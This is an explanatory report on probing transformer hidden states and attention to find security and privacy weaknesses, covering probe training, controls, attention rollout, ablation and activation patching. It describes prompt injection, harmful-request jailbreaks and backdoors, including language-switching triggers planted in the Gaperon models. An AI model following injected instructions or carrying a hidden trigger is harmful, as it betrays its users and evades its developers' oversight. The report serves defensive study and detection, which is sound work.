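# Probing the hidden states and attention of trained transformers for security and privacy vulnerabilities

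## What is post-hoc probing, and what counts as a vulnerability?

In post-hoc probing, researchers run text through a trained neural network, record the intermediate values it computes, and test whether those values carry a particular piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word or the presence of a hidden instruction in a web page. "Post-hoc" means that the analysis comes after training and had no part in shaping the network. This report covers transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current language model.

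Probing began in the 2010s, when researchers interested in linguistics tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer of a network. It was later applied to security. *Language Model Research* (Diehl Martinez, Africa et al., 2025), which presents a toolkit for training small language models, describes researchers who intercept a model's internal values and follow the flow of information through it to discover security or privacy vulnerabilities. According to the paper, a practical reason for probing after training is that training runs seldom leave a detailed record of the model's internal workings, so most people have only the finished model to examine.

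### One sentence in a transformer

Software called a tokenizer splits the sentence "Anna lives in Leeds" into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary, which can be whole words or fragments of words. If each word is one token, the sentence has four. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its starting vector. In a 181-million-parameter model that Diehl Martinez and colleagues released, the list has 768 entries. The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in that model), and after each layer every token has a new vector, its hidden state.

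A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it:

h(layer l) = h(layer l−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that takes the sum of the old hidden state and the attention output and transforms it at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes the update this way and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, most of which can be absorbed into the neighbouring calculations.

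The hidden state after layer 12 is the sum of the embedding and 24 added vectors, two from each layer. Information that an early layer added can therefore remain in the final hidden state, whether or not any later step uses it.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A head multiplies each hidden state by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The score for each pair is their dot product divided by the square root of the head's vector size. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

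Suppose that at the word "in" a head's scores are 2 for "Anna", 1 for "lives" and 0 for "in" itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions, passes the mixture through one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state of "in". Doing this at every position gives the head's attention pattern. With invented numbers for the other rows, it might look like this:

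| Position being updated | Anna | lives | in | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lives | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Leeds | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each row sums to 1. The upper-right entries are zero because this is a decoder transformer, which generates text from left to right, and no position can attend to a later one. The hidden state of "Anna" therefore contains no information about "Leeds", but the hidden state of "Leeds" can contain information about all four words. So researchers who want a single vector to represent a whole input often use the hidden state at the last position.

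To produce the next token, the model multiplies the last position's final hidden state by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts those scores into probabilities.

Even for this four-token input, the 12-layer model produces 4 × 12 × 768 = 36,864 hidden-state values. It also produces 144 attention patterns, one for each of the 12 heads in each layer.

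### Checkpoints, probes and access

A model's weights, the numbers that fill the matrices just described, store everything it has learned. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved during training or at the end of it. Diehl Martinez and colleagues' default settings save one every 1,000 training steps, and each checkpoint of their largest model, which has 570 million parameters, takes up 7.5 gigabytes. Hidden states, by contrast, exist only while the model runs, and they change with every input. During probing, researchers keep the weights frozen, or unchanged, and copy out the hidden states using a hook, which is code attached to a layer.

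A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those copies. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the total as a score for some property. It learns its coefficients from labelled examples, such as hidden states from documents with and without a hidden instruction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares linear probes to thermometers because they take a reading without changing the model.

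According to Barez and colleagues, a high probe score shows that the information can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property in the examples. A low score doesn't prove that the property is absent, because it may be encoded in a form too complicated for that probe. To learn whether the model depends on the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes.

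Post-hoc probing requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal values. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and look at outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes grey-box access as falling between the two, with a partial view of the model such as some activations or output probabilities. It also describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In principle, an auditor could train a probe under this arrangement.

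Papers define white-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, and uses "grey-box" for a company that has the logs and prompts of a model it deploys but not its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats white-box access as typically excluding the training data. This difference matters a lot for some privacy questions. A researcher with the weights but not the training data can build a test for whether a document was in the training set, but has no sure way to check the results.

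Outsiders rarely get access to the hidden states and attention of the leading commercial models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, and the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. That leaves probing mostly to developers working on their own models and to anyone working on models with public weights.

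### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a probe scores seven documents for hidden instructions. The three that contain them score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each positive with each negative makes 12 pairs. The documents at 0.9 and 0.7 outrank all four clean ones, and the document at 0.4 outranks three, so 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The AUC is that fraction, about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

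AUC does not determine which threshold to use. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe catches two of the three bad documents and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, but lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three with the same one false alarm. AUC also does not reflect how rare positive cases are in ordinary use, which matters a great deal for a detector that runs all day.

### Privacy and security vulnerabilities

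A vulnerability, in this setting, is a weakness of the model or of the system around it that lets someone obtain information they should not have, or obtain behaviour that the developer or user did not want. (Using a language model to find bugs in software, the task that Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, study from the inside, is a different matter, since there the flaw lies in the software under inspection.)

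Privacy vulnerabilities leak information. Suppose again that the text is "Anna lives in Leeds". If a user types it and somebody who obtains only the hidden states can reconstruct the words, that is inversion. If somebody can work out that the sentence was in the model's training data, that is membership inference. This can do harm even when the sentence itself is not secret. For example, finding that a person is in a set of patient records reveals that they were a patient. If the model completes "Anna lives in" with "Leeds" because it has memorised a training document about a real Anna, it has leaked personal data. Inversion affects the text the model is currently processing, while the other two threats affect the text it was trained on.

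Security vulnerabilities involve behaviour that an attacker can cause. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model appears normal. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will process, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. This requires no tampering with training. A third vulnerability is compliance with harmful requests, where the attacker is the user and looks for wording that gets past the model's training to refuse.

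The division between security and privacy is a convenience, and some attacks belong to both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the property they violate. It lists membership inference and data extraction under privacy, but backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, and prompt injection under integrity, privacy and misuse. For example, an injected instruction to forward the user's mail hijacks the model's behaviour and gives the attacker private information. For probing, it is more useful to distinguish vulnerabilities by what the probe has to recognise, such as an injected instruction that the model is following or a memorised address.

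### What "finding a vulnerability" can mean

Papers in this area use the same phrase for three quite different achievements, and ample evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

One use of probing is to audit a checkpoint before deployment, for example to find out whether it has a backdoor or has memorised personal data. The auditor does not know any backdoor's trigger and may not know whether one exists. Convincing evidence that an auditing tool works therefore requires testing it on many models, both clean and tampered with, including some altered by methods the tool was not designed around. Testing thousands of inputs on a single model is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the tool works on other models. Finding no vulnerability is also weaker evidence than finding one. Barez and colleagues list auditing for encoded sensitive information as a proper use of probes and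 judging a model's safety from probing results as an improper one.

Another use of probes is to flag dangerous inputs while the model runs. Barez and colleagues accept probes for this purpose because a filter only has to detect the danger, and nobody has to show how the model processes it. But there must be evidence that the probe responds to the danger itself. If every injected document in the training examples is a web page and every clean one is an email, a probe can reach an AUC of 1.0 by recognising web pages. To rule this out, the probe should be tested out of distribution, on data from a different source than its training data, and compared with a simple classifier that sees only the text.

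False alarms also need to be counted, because when attacks are rare, even a probe with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 out of a million documents contain an injected instruction, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest has an AUC of at least 0.94, but it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

The remaining sense is a demonstration that an attacker who sees the model's internals could learn something from them. The researcher plays the attacker and rebuilds sentences from hidden states. The sentences must come from text that the attack was not trained on, and the reconstructions must be clearly better than guesses made without the hidden states. The standard objection to probes, that the model may not use the information they find, mostly doesn't apply here, because a name left over in a hidden state from earlier processing is just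 as exposed as one that the model relies on. The weak point is the assumption that an attacker can get the hidden states. The reconstruction threatens no one without that access, so the demonstration has to include a plausible account of how the hidden states would leave the machine that computed them.

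## How are hidden states and attention captured and read?

Suppose a developer wants a probe that recognises web pages containing a hidden instruction. The developer collects pages with and without one, labels them, and runs each through the model while hooks copy the hidden states. The developer then trains a classifier to predict the labels from some of the copied states and tests it on the rest. Most security probes follow some version of this procedure, and the choices at each step affect how far the test score can be trusted.

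### Attaching hooks

Most researchers run open models in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. A user can attach a function, called a hook, to any layer, and PyTorch runs the hook on the layer's output each time the layer finishes. The model's behavior doesn't change if the hook only copies the output. Researchers can also use a hook to intervene, because if it returns a new value, PyTorch passes that value to the next layer in place of the original output.

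Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, presents a library of that name and compares it with several others, most of which rely on PyTorch's hooks underneath. Four of them suit work on transformers:

| Tool | Models it accepts | What it can read | How a user changes values | Ready-made analysis methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Transformers it can convert to its own format | Named points in every layer, including each head's attention pattern | Functions attached to those points | None |
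| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Inputs and outputs of any component | Assigning a new value in ordinary code | None |
| pyvene | Any PyTorch model | Components listed in a configuration | Interventions listed in the configuration, which can be combined | None |
| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | Outputs and gradients of any component | Getting and setting values, much as in nnsight | More than 25 |

Poupart chose the features in his comparison to highlight TDHook's strengths. The number of ready-made methods matters little to someone who only wants to save hidden states, and any of the four tools would work for the web-page probe. TransformerLens gives attention patterns the same name in every model family, but its conversion step takes extra memory, and it scaled poorly to larger models in Poupart's benchmark. TDHook can stop a run at a chosen layer, which saves time if the probe reads only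 an early layer.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Developers seldom know in advance which layer has the clearest signal, so they usually record the hidden states at every layer and train a separate probe on each. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. They gave it 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation), and saved the hidden state of the last input token at every layer. They then trained 41 probes to predict the type of reasoning, one for the embeddings and one for each layer. Accuracy was near chance (one in three) in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

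Saving the wrong vector is easy. In *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one reply lists common mistakes. Some software counts the embeddings as layer 0 and some does not, so "layer 16" can mean two different layers. Some models also normalise the last hidden state before returning it. A model picks each new token from the hidden state of the token before it, and the new token gets its own hidden state only when the model reads it back in. The person who wrote the reply compared these two hidden states in a small Qwen model and found them only moderately similar, in an informal check that anyone with the model can repeat.

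A probe's result can depend on which tokens' hidden states it reads. In a decoder, the last token's hidden state may not contain the relevant information, even though it can draw on every earlier token. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. The probes read the hidden states of the model's written reasoning, where the answer was readable only at certain tokens. A linear probe got 31.85% right, not much better than guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token before it classifies, got 87.98%.

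A probe that reads only the last token may miss an instruction in the middle of a long page. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens may not fix this, because a 20-token instruction on a 2,000-token page makes up only 1% of the tokens averaged.

### Training and testing the probe

The standard probe is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability p that the page contains an instruction:

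p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds the linear probe's coefficients, b is its constant, and w·h + b is its score. With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), coefficients of (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65. For more than two classes, the probe computes one score per class and applies softmax.

Training adjusts w and b to make −log p small for pages that contain an instruction and −log(1 − p) small for pages that don't. Researchers usually add L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared coefficients that keeps them from growing very large.

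When hidden states have 5,120 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 750 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so its accuracy on its own training examples means almost nothing. Sahoo and colleagues therefore used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the examples into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

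Held-out examples help only if they are separate from the training examples. If the developer made 50 web pages from one template, all 50 belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe can recognise the template. Choosing the best of 41 layers by its test score also inflates that score a little, because some layers will do well by luck. It is cleaner to pick the layer on one held-out set and report the score on another.

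### Why attention is harder to record

Eager attention, the simplest implementation, computes the scores, the softmax weights and the weighted sum of value vectors in separate steps. This briefly leaves the full attention pattern in memory, where a hook can copy it.

Most models now run with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a single GPU program that does all of these steps. It works through the tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals for each row. For the word "in" from "Anna lives in Leeds", a head's scores for "Anna", "lives" and "in" were 2, 1 and 0. If the first block holds "Anna" and "lives", the kernel adds their exponentials, 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and sums their value vectors weighted by those exponentials. It then discards the scores. The next block adds 1.00 for "in", which brings the total to 11.11, and the kernel divides the weighted sum of value vectors by that total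 at the end. (It also subtracts a running maximum from the scores to avoid very large numbers.) The output matches the eager version up to rounding, but the finished weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are never stored together, so a hook cannot copy them.

To get the attention weights, a user has to turn off the fused attention kernel. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user loads the model with its attention implementation set to "eager", instead of FlashAttention or PyTorch's fused version, and requests the attention weights as an output. Hidden states can be read with the fused kernel on, because it works inside the layer and the layer's output is the same.

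Fused kernels avoid storing the full patterns because the patterns are enormous. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, reading 2,048 tokens at 2 bytes per number:

- All attention patterns take 32 × 32 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, about 8.6 GB.
- All 33 sets of hidden states, including the embeddings, take 33 × 2,048 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, about 0.55 GB.

Doubling the text length doubles the storage needed for hidden states but quadruples the storage needed for attention, to about 34 GB. That may be manageable for a single document, but not for the thousands in a training set. By contrast, the last token's hidden states at all layers take only 0.27 MB per document, so 10,000 documents fit in 2.7 GB.

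Researchers can avoid storing the full attention patterns. A hook can compute a few statistics from one layer's patterns, which take up about 0.27 GB here, and discard the patterns before the next layer runs. Researchers can also leave the fused kernel on, record the queries and keys, and recompute only the rows they need. The last token's row from every head takes up about 4 MB. The recomputation has to apply the same position encoding and masking as the model, or the attention weights will be wrong.

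### Reducing attention to a few numbers

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every document, but attention patterns grow with the text. Researchers therefore often summarise each row. If a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, three common statistics are:

- Entropy: H(i) = −Σ a(i, j) log₂ a(i, j), summed over j
- Concentration: C(i) = the largest a(i, j) in the row
- Mean distance: D(i) = Σ a(i, j) × |i − j|, summed over j

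Suppose the fourth token in a text attends to the four tokens so far. An even spread and a sharp focus on the first token give these values:

| Weights | Entropy | Concentration | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.5 tokens |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | about 0.24 bits | 0.97 | 2.94 tokens |

In the first row, each weight contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. In the second row, the large weight contributes 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 bits, and each small weight contributes 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 bits.

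Averaging each statistic over a document's tokens gives one number per head. The three statistics would therefore give a probe 3,072 inputs for the model above, which has 1,024 heads.

Differences in length can mislead such a probe. The maximum entropy is log₂ of the number of tokens in view, which is 2 bits for four tokens and 11 bits for 2,048. If the pages with hidden instructions are longer than the clean ones, entropy can separate the two groups by length alone. Dividing entropy by its maximum, or matching the two groups for length, reduces the problem.

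### What researchers found in attention heads in 2019

Much of the interest in attention statistics goes back to three papers from 2019. One of them, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a Google transformer in which tokens can attend in both directions. Some heads attended mostly to the next or previous word, and some spread their attention over the whole text. One head picked out the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always chose a word at a fixed distance. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Changing the attention to that token barely altered BERT's output, so a token can receive a lot of attention without having much effect on the output.

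Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied English-Russian translation models and measured each head's "confidence", the concentration defined above averaged over tokens, excluding the end-of-sentence marker. Confident heads tended to matter more to the output, and many had a recognisable function, such as attending to a neighbouring word. The clear exception was a first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. It had low confidence but mattered more than any other head in its layer. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points.

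Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed, and removing four of those improved it. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues could remove more, probably because they kept training the encoder as they pruned it, which let the remaining heads adjust. Either way, a head with a striking attention pattern can be dispensable.

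### Does a high score mean the model uses the information?

A model may also not use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, share this objection with Barez and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues are promoting an alternative, a model trained to be interpretable from the start, but the objection holds whether or not that alternative works. For example, the hidden state of "Leeds" has to identify the word somehow. Given enough labelled examples, a probe could learn from that identity alone that Leeds is a city, is in England, or has a five-letter name, even if the model never uses any of these facts.

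Researchers need to check that a probe's score isn't due to the probe's own learning or a quirk of the dataset before they ask whether the model uses the information.

**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task with meaningless answers. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible labels, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

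| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one, so it used its extra capacity mostly to memorise. Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on ELMo, a recurrent network from before transformers became standard, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the architecture.

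*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that the control task is unlike language and easiest for a probe that only memorises, because a word like "love" always has the same label in the task but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states. The encoding is longer if a probe needs many examples or a complicated rule, even when the final accuracy is the same.

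A good control for a probe preserves any shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore the correct answer when researchers copy it into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label. All 50 probes in the main results score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

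Shuffling all labels at random is a more common check but a much weaker one. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sort the evidence supplied to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and fell to about 0.33 with shuffled ones. This drop is evidence against errors such as test examples leaking into training. But shuffling removes every link between labels and inputs, so a probe that had learned only the length of the documents would show the same drop.

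**Text-only baselines.** A more direct check is to train a classifier on the same examples and split, using the text but not the model's hidden states or attention. Clark and colleagues did this for a probe that combined all of BERT's attention heads with standard word vectors to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The probe got 77% right, while a small network given only the word vectors and the distances between words got 58%. BERT's attention therefore accounts for at most 19 points of the probe's accuracy.

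High accuracy can be misleading without such a comparison, as with the 100% that Sahoo and colleagues reported. Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the benchmark. A probe they trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%. The number of answer options was one clue to the benchmark, but accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four options.

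They then subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, and accuracy fell to about 33.5%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the test doesn't establish that. Each type of reasoning had its own single benchmark, so removing what the benchmark predicted also removed any real trace of deduction. Determining whether format or reasoning produced the separation would require several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, with some held out for testing.

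**Randomly initialised networks.** A third comparison replaces the trained weights with random ones and retrains the probe. Random layers still produce different vectors for different words, so a probe can learn which vectors go with which label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Its experiments compare probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies.

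Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of BERT, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The trained model also did better on a third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. For this task, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered that to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

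These results come from small models and easy tasks that depend heavily on individual words, so they don't show that probes on large models fail in general. Random networks also do poorly on some tasks. When Clark and colleagues randomised all of BERT except its embeddings, their grammar probe's score fell from 77% to 30%, close to the 26% from always choosing the next word. But the problem may persist in larger models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, and automatic scores for how easily each feature can be described. Random versions of a 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained narrowed in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

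If the web-page probe does as well on a randomised copy of the model as on the trained one, it is probably detecting words such as "ignore" and "instead", and a simple text filter would do the same job.

**Testing for use.** A probe can pass these checks and still read information the model doesn't use, so researchers also alter hidden states and measure the effect. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for one type of reasoning from the average for another, then added the resulting direction at layer 32 while the model wrote its answers. This scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.286. This negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would have been, because a different layer or strength might have had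 an effect.

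## How is the flow of information through a transformer traced?

A probe can show that the hidden state of "Leeds" contains information about "Anna", but not how the information got there or whether it affects the next word. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so tracing the information means finding the attention heads that moved it and then the components that turned it into output.

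Researchers could trace information flow to learn how a planted trigger takes over a model's output. Diehl Martinez and colleagues cite two works for research on information flow and vulnerabilities, but neither appears to trace anything inside a model. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) studies what models learn from text that training penalises, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature. Two 2026 studies of models with planted triggers are better examples, and they use most of the methods below.

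### Reading attention weights

The simplest method is to run the model and look at its attention weights. The head in the earlier example gave "Anna" a weight of 0.67 at the word "in", which suggests that it copied something about Anna. But the value vector for "Anna" may contain nothing relevant, and later layers may not use what the head adds. A large weight therefore shows only that the head could have passed on relevant information. If the weight is near zero, a direct transfer through that head is unlikely.

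Two papers from 2019 began a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. They could often find attention weights that were very different from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-entry value vectors of 4, 4 and 1. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4, and weights of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) give 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 3.4. The next layer receives the same number either way, so the prediction can't depend on which of the first two tokens got more attention.

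In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the network fixed. Training adjusts the attention and the rest of the network together, so the substitute weights might not belong to any model that training could produce. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

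Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude from this dispute that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the model's internal values. These tests can determine whether a particular model depends on a particular head or link for a given set of inputs. Security investigators rarely need to know what should count as an explanation, which the tests can't determine.

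### Attention rollout

Information can also travel indirectly. If "lives" takes in information from "Anna" in layer 1 and "in" attends to "lives" in layer 2, information about Anna can reach "in". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, adds up such routes by multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers.

The usual version first averages the heads in each layer to get one pattern, A. It then mixes A equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each layer keeps the old hidden state and adds to it:

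Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

For two layers, the rollout is Â₂ × Â₁. Suppose that in layer 1 "lives" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Anna" and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, "in" gives 0.8 to "lives" and 0.2 to itself. Otherwise every token attends only to itself. With the columns in the order Anna, lives, in, the rows are:

| Position | Â₁ | Â₂ | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
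| lives | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| in | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.16, 0.24, 0.60) |

The last row of the rollout is 0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1). It gives "Anna" a 16% share in the hidden state of "in", even though "in" does not attend to "Anna" in either layer.

The 16% from rollout doesn't measure information, because rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, treats all the heads in a layer alike, and assumes that the old hidden state and the attention output count equally. A high value identifies a path worth testing. Ruling out a path would take a value of exactly zero, but softmax never gives zero weight to a token that the head is allowed to attend to.

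### Blocking attention links

Researchers can test a path by blocking a link in it. They set the link's score to minus infinity before softmax, which gives the link zero weight and raises the other weights so that they still sum to 1. Blocking the link from "in" to "Anna" leaves exponentials of 2.72 for "lives" and 1.00 for "in", so their weights become 0.73 and 0.27. If this changes the model's output in a way that blocking links to other tokens doesn't, the model was using information that came through the blocked link.

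Cutting one link can miss an indirect route, so researchers often block a link in many layers at once and vary the range of layers. If blocking the link in layers 0 to 10 removes a behaviour, but blocking it in every layer from 11 onwards leaves the behaviour intact, the information must have crossed by layer 10.

### Ablating heads

Ablation removes an attention head's entire contribution. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, which is less likely to push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If removing the head harms a behaviour much more than removing random heads does, and leaves other abilities mostly intact, the head probably carries information that the behaviour depends on.

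A head can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect while removing both has a large one. Some backup heads also become active only when another head is missing. Since a single head can serve several functions, a drop in performance doesn't always identify what information the head carried.

### Activation patching

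Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a prompt with a real trigger and the same prompt with a fake one. It takes three runs:

1. Researchers run the model on the clean input, which produces the behaviour, and save the internal values.
2. They run it on a corrupted input, which doesn't produce the behaviour.
3. They repeat the corrupted run but replace one internal value with the saved one.

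If copying a value from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, that value carried information that distinguishes the two inputs. Researchers can also copy a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the original. Patching is usually stronger evidence than ablation because it can restore a behaviour as well as break it, and because the replacement comes from a run on a closely matched input.

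Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured the effect of each patch on a trigger that makes a model write French. Their measure, LD, is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones:

Recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) × 100%

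The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when random noise replaced the trigger's embeddings. A patch that raised LD from −0.9 to 2.3 would therefore have a recovery of 3.2 / 6.4, or 50%.

The choice of corruption can change the result. With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in 6 of 10 test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Most results barely changed, but recovery at layer 3 was 1% with noise and 47% with words. Claims about the exact layer where a signal first appears therefore deserve some caution.

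*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues for building more transparent models and criticises patching because it handles one specific behaviour at a time and needs labelled data for that behaviour. This is a serious limitation in the search for backdoors, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't make the clean run.

### A trigger planted in pretraining

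Gaperon is a family of French-English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data for researchers to study. A three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) covers both triggers in all three model sizes. Kulumba and colleagues looked more closely at the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The same five people wrote both papers, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

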